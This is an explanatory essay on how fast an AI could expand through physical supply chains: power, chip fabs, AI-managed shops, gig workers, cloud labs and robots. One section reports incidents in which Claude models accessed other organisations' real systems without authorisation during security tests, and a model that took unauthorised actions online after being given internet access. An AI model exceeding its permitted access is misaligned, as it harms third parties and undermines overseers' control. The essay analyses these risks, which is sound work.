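Power can take much longer. Three companies dominate the market for large gas turbines, and all of them have long queues. By August 2026 GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts (Jaffe, 2026). The company's output is 20 gigawatts a year, rising to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), so the queue would take about four and a half years to clear. The queue is still growing, and in October the company expected at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year. New customers are reserving turbines for 2031, according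 to Utility Dive, and only about a fifth of the customers are data centres. Siemens Energy has no free slots until its 2028 financial year, and Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that delivery now takes up to five years.

The equipment between the power station and the data centre is also slow to arrive. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks. Connecting to the grid can take longer. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a connection almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2024, the utility Dominion warned developers in northern Virginia that large new data centres might wait up to seven years.

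Neighbours can stop a project. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion worth of US data centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026) also mentions construction halts in parts of the US where power is short. A cleverer AI could design a quieter site that uses less water, but the county board would still have to approve it.

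Patel nevertheless thinks power won't be the main limit, because data centres can generate their own. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generators, including converted aircraft engines, truck-type piston engines and ship engines. These can cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as a large turbine plant, but the extra cost adds only a few cents to the hourly cost of a chip. Patel expects about half of new data centre capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade.

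He also points out that the American grid is big enough to meet demand on the hottest summer afternoons, so it has spare capacity the rest of the year. If batteries or backup plants covered those few hours, he thinks data centres could use about 200 gigawatts more, though he admits the regulations make this difficult.

Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A company tied to one location may well wait years for electricity, but chips were the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in 2026, as TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said.

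### Adding up the delays

| Step | Time | Suppliers | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | 1–2 months, or immediate from stock | Five main companies | Run furnaces, inspect, repair |
| Processor dies | 10–15 weeks | TSMC for about 90% | Adjust and repair machines, trace faults |
| Memory (at the same time) | Similar | Three | The same |
| Testing and packaging | 9–12 weeks | Mostly TSMC | Set up and repair equipment |
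| Servers | 1–2 months | Several large assemblers | Fit racks, hoses and cables |
| Data centre (at the same time) | 8 months or more | Many | Building, wiring, plumbing |
| Power (at the same time) | Under a year to 7 years | Three for large turbines, many for small generators | Installation, line work |

If a fab has room for the order and blank wafers are in stock, the chips take five to eight months from the first layer to a working server. Building the data centre takes at least eight months, so the new chips could be running in about eight months at the earliest, if the owner can also get generators.

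In 2026 the fabs had no spare capacity. CNAS reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre production is sold out through 2028, and that customers have booked the whole output of a planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction has begun. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Producing the chips adds five to eight months, for a total of roughly two and a half to five years. If the new fab needs more EUV machines than ASML can supply, ASML and its suppliers have to expand first.

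Better planning could shorten some of this. A wafer spends much of its 10 to 15 weeks waiting for a free machine. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where work arrives at random:

time at a machine = processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the machine is busy)

According to a simple queueing formula, a wafer takes 3.3 times its processing time to get through a machine that is busy 70% of the time, and 10 times its processing time if the machine is busy 90% of the time. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines went from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to 100% or more by the end of the year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. Fabs do much better than the formula because they schedule their work, but each wafer still takes longer when they run closer to capacity. They can move a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue, and an AI might find a schedule that saves a couple of weeks on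 all wafers. Better scheduling couldn't make a machine that handles 75 wafers an hour process 150, or grow a crystal in an afternoon. Someone would have to design and build better machines to do that.

The largest avoidable delay is in deciding to build. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had started. The memory companies were losing money in 2023, and past gluts had bankrupted most of their competitors in an industry that had more than 20 sizeable producers in the 1990s. Patel says each company in the supply chain orders a little less than its customers want, so the shortfall grows by the time orders reach ASML. An AI that could forecast demand convincingly, or an owner willing to pay years in advance, might have brought new fabs forward by a year or two.

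### Putting a better design through an old factory

A chip factory prints whatever pattern is on the masks, so a better chip doesn't need a new factory if it uses the same manufacturing process. In March 2026, when sales of the older H200 to China stalled, Nvidia switched some of its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin.

But each new design has to go through the fab at least twice. Even if an AI produced a flawless design in one afternoon, TSMC would still have to make new masks, process test wafers through all 70 layers and package the chips for engineers to test. That takes between four and a half and six months, and the first production chips would take about as long again. The shortest round is therefore nine months to a year, compared with two or three years for a typical new chip today. A fault in the first version usually adds several more months, although some faults affect only the upper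 layers and can be fixed faster, using half-finished wafers that fabs keep for this purpose.

The gains can be large. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use nearly the same manufacturing process, yet Patel says that Blackwell is around 20 times faster at running models such as DeepSeek's at 100 tokens a second, mainly because of better connections between chips. That is a favourable case. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that calculations per second across all leading chips have risen only about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so measures of raw speed leave out much of the improvement.

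A better design also spreads quickly when sales are growing fast. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold every year, the latest year's chips provide 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A design that doubled the performance of that year's chips would raise the world's total by 60%.

Forethought is fairly optimistic about this loop. In the past, each doubling of hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in the amount of computing a dollar buys. Forethought gives 65% odds that the chip design loop could keep accelerating by itself, and 80% for chip production, since twice as many robots could build twice as many factories. Those odds exclude obstacles such as regulation, and they are for whether growth speeds up, not how soon. Each round of chip design takes nine months or more, so that loop can run at most 13 times in a decade. A production loop that has to build a fab each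 time can run two to five times. Forethought expects the delays to shrink as the technology improves. They could shrink most in chip design, because engineers now spend much of each round on work an AI could do.

### Can the growth in chips last?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Most claims that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months are based on this figure. Epoch AI's newer *AI chips* puts growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. The older figure includes 2023, when growth was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

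If each year's chips are 1.6 times faster, the number sold must also rise about 1.6-fold a year for total computing power to grow 2.5-fold. Until recently, AI companies could get many of those extra chips by outbidding phone and laptop makers for existing factory space, but now there is much less left to take. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025. They used only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers, but by 2026 CNAS listed these wafers among the tightest shortages. CNAS also reports that AI accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the memory chips used to make HBM, though Patel says consumer devices still use more than half of all memory. He expects smartphone sales, once 1.4 billion a year, to fall to about 800 million in 2026.

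TSMC has been expanding its packaging lines, but more slowly each year. Based on the middle of Epoch AI's estimates, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, 1.9-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026.

Patel expects about 700 EUV machines to be in use by 2030, which sets a rough ceiling on growth. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce enough each year to use 200 gigawatts, compared with the 20 to 30 gigawatts added in 2026. That amount would then grow 1.6 to 1.8 times a year. Chips also do about 40% more calculation per watt each year, so computing power would grow 2.2 to 2.5 times a year. The present growth rate could therefore just about last until 2030, if nobody used advanced chips for anything else.

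After that, growth would have to slow. A hundred new machines a year would add only 14% to a stock of 700, so with the same efficiency gains, computing power sold would grow about 1.6-fold a year. Patel leaves out faster machines for simplicity, but they would raise this limit. ASML, for example, plans to double the power of its light source.

Money might run out first. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion a year, around 8% of world economic output. Cunningham and colleagues list capital, power and economic growth as possible limits on compute. AI would need to earn a great deal to justify that spending, and an AI that did most office work might earn that much. But the revenue would have to arrive years before the chips, since somebody has to pay for the fabs and EUV machines first.

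### What the textbooks leave out

So far we have assumed that the people in these factories keep coming to work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about what would happen if those workers stopped. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge about particular machines, such as the settings that prevent a certain fault.

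Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, answers that companies will have trained AI on this work before then, because automating it is profitable. She adds that an AI that learns quickly could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee isn't sure that automation would pay so well. Fabs have already automated most routine work, and replacing the rest of the staff would save their salaries without making the machines run faster. This seems to overlook the larger benefit of getting new fabs running sooner. By Patel's count, a fab that processes 25,000 advanced wafers a month could supply 0.45 gigawatts of Rubin chips each month. At Bernstein's prices, that is enough for about $15 billion of computing equipment, assuming the memory is available. Starting such a fab even a few weeks sooner would be worth more than years of wages.

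Lee has stronger evidence that the knowledge is hard to get. Intel and Samsung buy EUV machines from the same supplier as TSMC and employ thousands of experienced engineers, yet they still lag behind TSMC. Patel thinks Elon Musk could build a clean room for a giant fab in a year or two, but couldn't quickly develop the process that runs in it. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production.

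New factories abroad show that the knowledge can be transferred, at least when people bring it. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it announced a delay to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The fab started production in late 2024 after all, and TSMC reported that about the same share of its chips worked as in Taiwan. TSMC's first fab in Japan, which makes older types of chip, went from groundbreaking to production in under three years. Both fabs had experienced staff and a working original to copy, so neither case tests Lee's concern.

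A closer test is the United States' attempt to remake Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear weapons. It had stopped producing Fogbank in 1989 and decided to resume around 2000, but it had kept few records and nearly all of the experts had left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product was faulty. They eventually discovered that modern purification was removing an impurity that the original material had needed and that the original workers had never known about. Production didn't resume until 2008. This supports Lee's point about how much can be missing from records. It also supports Cotra, because trial and error worked, and took years rather than decades for one material. A fab has hundreds of delicate steps, but an AI could work on many of them at once.

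How long trial and error takes depends mostly on how many experiments must be done in sequence. If a complete run through a fab takes three months, 20 years allows 80 runs in a row. Engineers can also test a few steps in days, and give each wafer in a batch different settings. A capable AI with enough robots, working machines, their fault logs and all the textbooks seems unlikely to need more than 80 full runs, so Lee's "decades" is probably too long. A few years seems more plausible, plus the time needed to relearn how to make spare parts, since ASML's engineers would be gone too.

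An isolated AI would be much worse off, because it would have neither the logs nor a fab to practise in. Cotra's first answer works only if chip companies let AI watch and do this work for years beforehand. She thinks somebody should map which jobs at TSMC people still do and track how the list shrinks.

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra guesses that physical bottlenecks and other obstacles would delay AI's spread through its own supply chain by at most a couple of years once it had the necessary abilities. Many fabs take longer than that to build. Her estimate depends on earlier AI systems having automated much of the chain by then. If they haven't, somebody would have to install the robots and train them in working fabs, and TSMC would be reluctant to stop a fully booked production line for that.

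## How much could it get done through people and existing machines?

People already run the mines, factories and power stations that an AI depends on. An AI without a body could act by telling those people what to do, or by sending commands to machines that already accept them.

### Workers with an AI manager

Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version of this idea, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells each of them exactly what to do. A worker could repair a pump without knowing how, because the AI would look at it and explain each step. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse. No published trial seems to have measured how well such guidance works across a whole job.

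The nearest real case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, opened the shop in April 2026. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had $100,000, a company card and internet access, and managed the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants and picked the staff. Two full-time employees do the work in the shop, and Andon Labs is their legal employer (Fortune, 2026).

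After five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid Anthropic for the AI. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month. Five months' rent and the AI would together come to about $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock and two people's wages. Andon Labs probably paid some of the bills separately, which would make the real loss larger.

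Many of Luna's mistakes were in ordinary management. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna didn't enforce the attendance policy it had written until Andon Labs told it to search its own records. People at the company then reviewed the employee's dismissal and carried it out. In June, two doctors came in to buy something while Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop couldn't take their money without authorisation.

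Other mistakes came from not knowing the place. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona suggested using the high-speed oven and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by May the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. It was still losing money in November, after an upgrade to a newer model. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) attributes the losses partly to Mona, which had stopped ordering pastries to avoid waste.

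An AI watching live video from the kitchen would probably have noticed that there was no stove, but better cameras wouldn't have helped with the attendance policy or the pastries. Both businesses are small, and Andon Labs set them up to find failures, so they are a poor guide to what a much more capable AI could do. But neither is evidence that AI managers in 2026 got more out of their workers than an average human manager would.

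### Buying errands online

An AI with a network connection and some money could pay people to do individual tasks without employing them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks to people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from its first weeks. The listings offered 12,049 places, at a median price of $25 each, and attracted 50,953 applications, or about four for every place.

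There is much less evidence of finished work. Only 37 of the listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired. An Ars Technica reporter described trying the site in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

Many of the customers may also be people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Site labels identified the requester as human for 676 of them and as an agent or bot for 72. But these labels are unreliable. In February, all 99 listings posted through the site's software channels were labelled "human", though people can use those channels too. About half of the tasks in May needed some physical action, and 404 of the 779 were already cancelled. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, cautions against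 generalising from early RentAHuman data until researchers have repeated the measurements on other sites and over a longer time.

A distant customer also has to check whether the worker did the job. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of the tasks required a photo, 27% a video and 11% proof of location. Such evidence works for delivering a parcel or photographing a shop window, but a photo won't show whether someone has tightened a bolt correctly.

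Unreliable workers matter most when a project has many steps. If each errand has a 90% chance of success and 20 errands all have to succeed, the project succeeds only 12% of the time. Hiring two people for every errand raises the success rate to 99% for each errand and 82% for the project. At $25 per worker for each errand, this would cost $1,000 in total. This assumes that the two workers fail independently and that the AI can tell which of them succeeded. Hiring a second worker is a cheap way to make simple jobs more reliable, but it helps little with skilled jobs because both workers may make the same mistake.

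RentAHuman could also supply some of the real-world data that an AI in a data centre lacks. Its page on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists data collection for AI and robotics companies among the site's current uses, along with an AI-managed laundromat.

### A laboratory that takes orders

In some laboratories, an AI can send instructions straight to the machines. OpenAI describes a cloud laboratory as one that people run remotely through software, while robots do the experiments and return the data. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients.

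GPT-5 proposed recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments that GPT-5 designed had serious design errors.

People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the programs that controlled the robots. When identical recipes gave very different results, the staff changed the stock solutions and tested them by hand. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, improved the DNA and the cell extract, and manually retested the most promising recipes in small tubes. Halfway through, they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous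 record. We can't tell how much of the 40% came from GPT-5's choices rather than these other changes.

Most of the six months went on work other than the physical reactions, such as getting hundreds of plates through the machines and improving the process. Each reaction usually took 20 hours, so six rounds in a row would need only five days. The last three rounds took two months, and a laboratory with more machines and fewer interruptions could probably go faster still.

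The robots could do only what Ginkgo had set them up to do. GPT-5 could choose what went into each reaction, but it couldn't move an instrument or clear a blocked tube. Factories that accept orders online have the same limit. A workshop can cut a metal part from a design file, but somebody usually has to load the metal, replace worn tools and pack the finished part.

### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

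*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note for Forethought, estimates how much more people could produce if AI directed their work. It multiplies three gains. Individual workers become twice as productive, better-run organisations produce three times as much, and office workers who move into manual jobs double the number of manual workers. The product is 12, which the note rounds down to about 10. Its summary suggests that this tenfold increase could happen within a few years.

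The estimate of the first gain is based on studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. A worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best of 700, produced 1.6 times as much as the average worker in one study and 1.9 times as much in another. To reach a factor of 2, AI would have to make the average worker better than almost anyone now doing the job. Davidson and Hadshar think this is possible because AI might find better methods than any worker uses today. But instructions through an earpiece can't give a worker strength or practised hands, and on many production lines the machines set the pace.

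The factor of 3 for organisations comes from differences in productivity between firms. Three studies imply that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations rather than three because AI couldn't quickly improve a firm's equipment.

Whether every firm could make this gain at once depends on why the best firms are ahead. If a factory is ahead because it wastes less material and has fewer breakdowns, every other factory can copy it. It helps if they all improve together, because a bakery baking three times as much bread needs more flour from the mills. But a shop may do well because it has the busiest corner in town, and other shops can't all move there. A firm may also look productive because it took customers from its rivals or can charge higher prices, and those advantages disappear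 when every firm tries to gain them.

The first two gains also overlap, since some firms do better because they employ better workers. Suppose better workers account for a factor of about 1.7 in a top firm's threefold lead, and better organisation for another 1.7. We have already counted the workers, so we should then multiply by 1.7 for organisation instead of 3.

Doubling the number of manual workers would double output only if they had enough tools and machines. In a standard economic formula, if labour earns 60% of income and equipment stays the same, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Adding a second shift could raise output by more than that, because it would use machines that now sit idle at night. But many expensive factories already run around the clock, and office workers would have to agree to move into manual jobs.

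| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.6 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.7 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 12, rounded down to 10 | About 4 |

The result could fall below the cautious values, because a shortage of machines would reduce the first two gains as well. But even a factor of 4 would be very large, since an economy growing 3% a year takes 47 years to quadruple.

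The effect on chip production would probably be smaller at first. In Patel's calculation, an EUV machine already runs 90% of the time, so perfect maintenance could add only about 11% to its hours. An AI directing people could help more by training the specialists who make the machines' mirrors, or by getting new fabs into production sooner.

### The last 1%

Lee objects that people would still have to do some of the work on site. If the AI needs something that a mine in Chile produces, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. He expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, because general-purpose robots that could do all of it would cost more. His examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and getting into crawl spaces to connect them.

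Suppose that machines do 99% of the work at 100 mines, but each mine still needs a person for five minutes at some unpredictable point in an eight-hour shift. The remaining work adds up to about eight hours, or one person's shift. But one person can't be at 100 mines, so the mines still need about 100 people, nearly as many as before the work was automated.

This is a serious problem for an AI trying to manage without people. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many it would need. The problem is smaller for an AI that directs people, because with good instructions the person at the mine wouldn't have to be a specialist and could look after the mine's pumps, the local power line and the telephone mast. The AI would still need people's cooperation in many places, and they would need time to travel between jobs.

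### How realistic is "no access"?

A completely sealed AI could use none of these routes, but its owners may be wrong to believe it is sealed. Anthropic (2026) reports four incidents, disclosed between July and September 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it searched its records, and it did not find one from January until August.

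The models didn't have to break out, because people had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The incidents therefore don't suggest that an AI could get out of a data centre with no outside connection, but they do show that it is risky to assume from the instructions alone that there is no connection.

People also connect AI systems on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to its robots to get results, and Andon Labs gave Luna a company card because a shop manager has to buy stock. An owner who wants an AI to earn money has similar reasons to connect it, so complete isolation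 is likely to be rare even if nobody makes a mistake.

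## Are robots held back by software or by their bodies?

An owner who connects an AI to robots no longer needs people to carry out every instruction, but most robots in 2026 can do only a few of the things people do. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause is poor software or poor bodies. If perfect control software appeared tomorrow, how much physical work could today's robots do?

If existing robots could do most physical work with better software, an isolated AI might be able to write that software in its data centre, and its owner could install it on every suitable robot within days. If they could do very little even with better software, people would first have to develop better hands, motors and batteries, which takes laboratories and factories.

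### The remote-control test

A human operator is the nearest thing we have to perfect control software. The operator sees through the robot's cameras and steers its arms with a headset or a pair of controllers. If a person can do a task through the robot but the robot's own software can't, the body is good enough for that task and only control is missing. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, which makes robot control software, makes this argument in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. He says that more than ten years ago, robots could clean a whole house if a person steered them.

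In two studies, people steering robots mostly succeeded at their tasks, but slowly. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people steered robot arms through ten tasks. With the best of four steering systems, they folded a towel in 39 of 40 attempts and handed over a cup in all 40. Folding the towel took 157 seconds with that system and 234 seconds with virtual-reality controls, so the time depended on the controls as well as the arms. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), two operators steering a humanoid robot carried tools successfully every time and completed 80% of their painting attempts, but both jobs took much longer than by hand.

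On a narrow task, software can control a robot almost as well as a human operator. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator used a humanoid robot to put a bottle in a box, succeeding in 96 of 100 attempts. Two models trained on recordings of those 96 successes then did the task by themselves in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts. In *JOIN* (2026), an expert operator completed all 20 attempts at a set of two-handed tasks, while two systems that did part of the work themselves completed 19 and 14. The expert was also faster on every task.

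Software also copes badly with small changes. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) reports on a model that learned to insert a pipe from 120 demonstrations and succeeded 93% of the time. When the researchers ran it on a second copy of the same robot arm, it succeeded only once in ten attempts. Slight differences in calibration and setup were enough to make it fail. People adapt to a new robot much faster. In *TeleDex* (2026), everyone who tried steering a robot hand could do all the tasks, such as opening an egg container, after two minutes of practice.

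Software and operators can also share control. In *SAPS* (2026), one way of combining a robot model's movements with an operator's corrections succeeded 98.3% of the time across three tasks. The model had learned useful movements but often failed when objects were in awkward positions, and the corrections helped it recover. This again suggests that the arm could do the tasks.

An operator's failure is harder to interpret, because people steering a robot lose much of what they normally rely on. *RoboDyna* (2026) tested twelve people with robotics experience on simulated tasks, which they did both by acting on the scene directly and by working through robot arms. On tasks that required predicting a moving object's path, their success rate fell from 67% to 27% when they used the arms. They understood the tasks equally well both times, so the arms and controls must have caused the difference.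 An AI connected directly to the motors might do better than a person using a controller.

The test can also make robots look better than they are. Researchers usually choose tasks they think their robot can do, and a trial of a few minutes doesn't show whether the robot would still work after a month.

### How robots learn

Cotra and Lee discuss this question, and Cotra thinks robots are held back more by limited cognitive ability than by their bodies, as self-driving cars were. Cars are a good example of the remote-control test because people had driven them for a century before software could. Engineers added cameras and other sensors, but the hardest part was teaching the software to handle everything that happens on a road.

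Many leading robot models resemble language models. The robot models take in camera images and a written instruction and predict the robot's next movements, sometimes 50 steps at a time. Developers first train the model on a wide range of data, then fine-tune it for a particular job. They have three main ways to teach it.

The most common way to train a robot is by demonstration. An operator steers the robot through a short action, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The model learns which movements go with which images. It also learns the operator's bad habits, and it may fail if the robot drifts into a position that isn't in the recordings.

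In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. This works well for walking and flying, but less well for handling objects, where the result depends on friction and on exactly where surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

The third way is trial and error. The robot attempts a task, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. Physical Intelligence used this method in November 2025 to make its robots faster and more reliable at real tasks. But real robots can practise only in real time. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, Google had a room full of robot arms practising around the clock but closed it.

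Cotra expects broad training to work for robots as it did for language. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but later a single kind of model learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Some early evidence supports this. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its general robot model on difficult household chores, using under nine hours of data for most of them. The model succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a model fine-tuned for the same chores but without the earlier robot training never succeeded.

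*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots could do by themselves in February. Warehouse robots could pick up and move many kinds of items with over 99% reliability. DYNA Robotics' machines had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. But no robot could assemble IKEA furniture or connect all the cables inside a PC. Rivière and Denain concluded that the main bottleneck was getting robots to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. That is mostly a problem of software and data.

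Later that month, Physical Intelligence described a laundry robot at a real business that worked without help 92% of the time (RoboHorizon, *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*, 2026). A person still had to help for almost five minutes of every hour.

Lee accepts that AI may have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he draws a different lesson from self-driving cars: even if software is the bottleneck, it may remain one for a long time. Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

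### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and watch the data that trained a large model of text and images. Robots need video matched to their own movements, and the largest dataset of that kind then reported contained about one year of data, which had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

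But that rate need not continue. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that makers shipped 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026. If all of them recorded eight hours of work a day, they would collect about 12,700 years of data annually and close the gap in eight years. Much of that data would be repetitive, though, and a model wouldn't learn to repair a pump from a million recordings of robots folding towels.

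Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs, letting them collect data, and gradually extending them to similar jobs. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. The machines rely on both learned models and conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move.

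Other companies hope to train robots on videos of people. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but exact finger movements are hard to recover from a flat picture. Recordings made for the purpose may work better. In *TouchBridge* (2026), robot models trained on 60 demonstrations that people gave with their own hands succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for models trained on 60 recordings of a robot steered by a person. People could record the hand demonstrations seven times faster, so this could be a much cheaper way to collect data.

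Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. The household chore results suggest that, after general training, a robot can learn from a few hours of examples to complete a new task about half the time. Succeeding almost every time may take far more data or better learning methods.

An isolated AI could work on those methods and on more realistic simulators, but Inference Magazine points out that testing a better robot controller requires a robot.

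### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks most humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued that robots can't learn to use their hands like people just by watching people use theirs. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They detect pressure, vibration and the tiny slips that make us grip harder.

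Brooks doubts that a model could learn dexterity just from more video, because nobody has a technology for recording, storing and playing back touch comparable to those for sound and images. Software learned to recognise speech partly because telephone engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit the parts of a sound that people need. Cameras did something similar for images.

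His most vivid example is a pair of films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, researchers have numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles with the matches and takes four times as long. The films show how much touch helps, but she still lights the match. A robot four times slower than a person could still be useful, especially if it works through the night. But the woman had spent her life learning to use matches with normal fingertips, and she could still feel the rest of her hand.

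The household chores that Physical Intelligence attempted test his argument more directly. Brooks had cited them in his essay as examples of how far robots had to go. They came from his colleague Benjie Holson, who expected some to need a sense of touch or a many-fingered hand. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter, used a key and turned a sock inside out, with ordinary cameras and two-fingered grippers. Holson admitted he had been wrong about what the tasks required, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

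This weakens Brooks's case because cameras and simple grippers can do more than he and Holson expected. It doesn't refute him, because a 52% success rate is far below what a factory needs. Brooks also has in mind tasks where cameras are little help, such as finding the right object in a bag by feel. A mechanic reaching behind an engine has the same problem.

Better touch seems to improve robots. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, put a touch sensor on a simple robot finger and reproduced its readings on the operator's fingertip with 32 tiny inflatable domes. Without looking, operators then pressed the correct one of two buttons 46% faster and rolled a peg 33% faster. A model trained on the improved peg-rolling demonstrations succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, compared with 12 of 19 for a model trained without them. The samples are too small to be sure that the success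 rate improved, but the first model was clearly faster.

The experiment supports both sides. Poor touch limited the operators, so the body matters. But the finger already had the sensor, and the improvement came from using its signals better. The sensor is a small start on the technology that Brooks says is missing, although 32 domes are far fewer than 1,000 receptors.

Inference Magazine lists other limits of robot bodies that better software alone wouldn't fix. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can hold 9 kilograms and the well-known five-fingered Shadow hand only 4. Electric motors are weak for their weight and become much less useful when made small enough for fingers. Most joints also need gearboxes, which add weight. The British research agency ARIA is funding alternatives, including artificial muscles, touch-sensitive skins and magnetic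 replacements for gears.

An AI could suggest new materials and arrangements for the parts of a robot's body, but somebody would still have to make an artificial skin, for example, to find out whether it survives a month of hard use.

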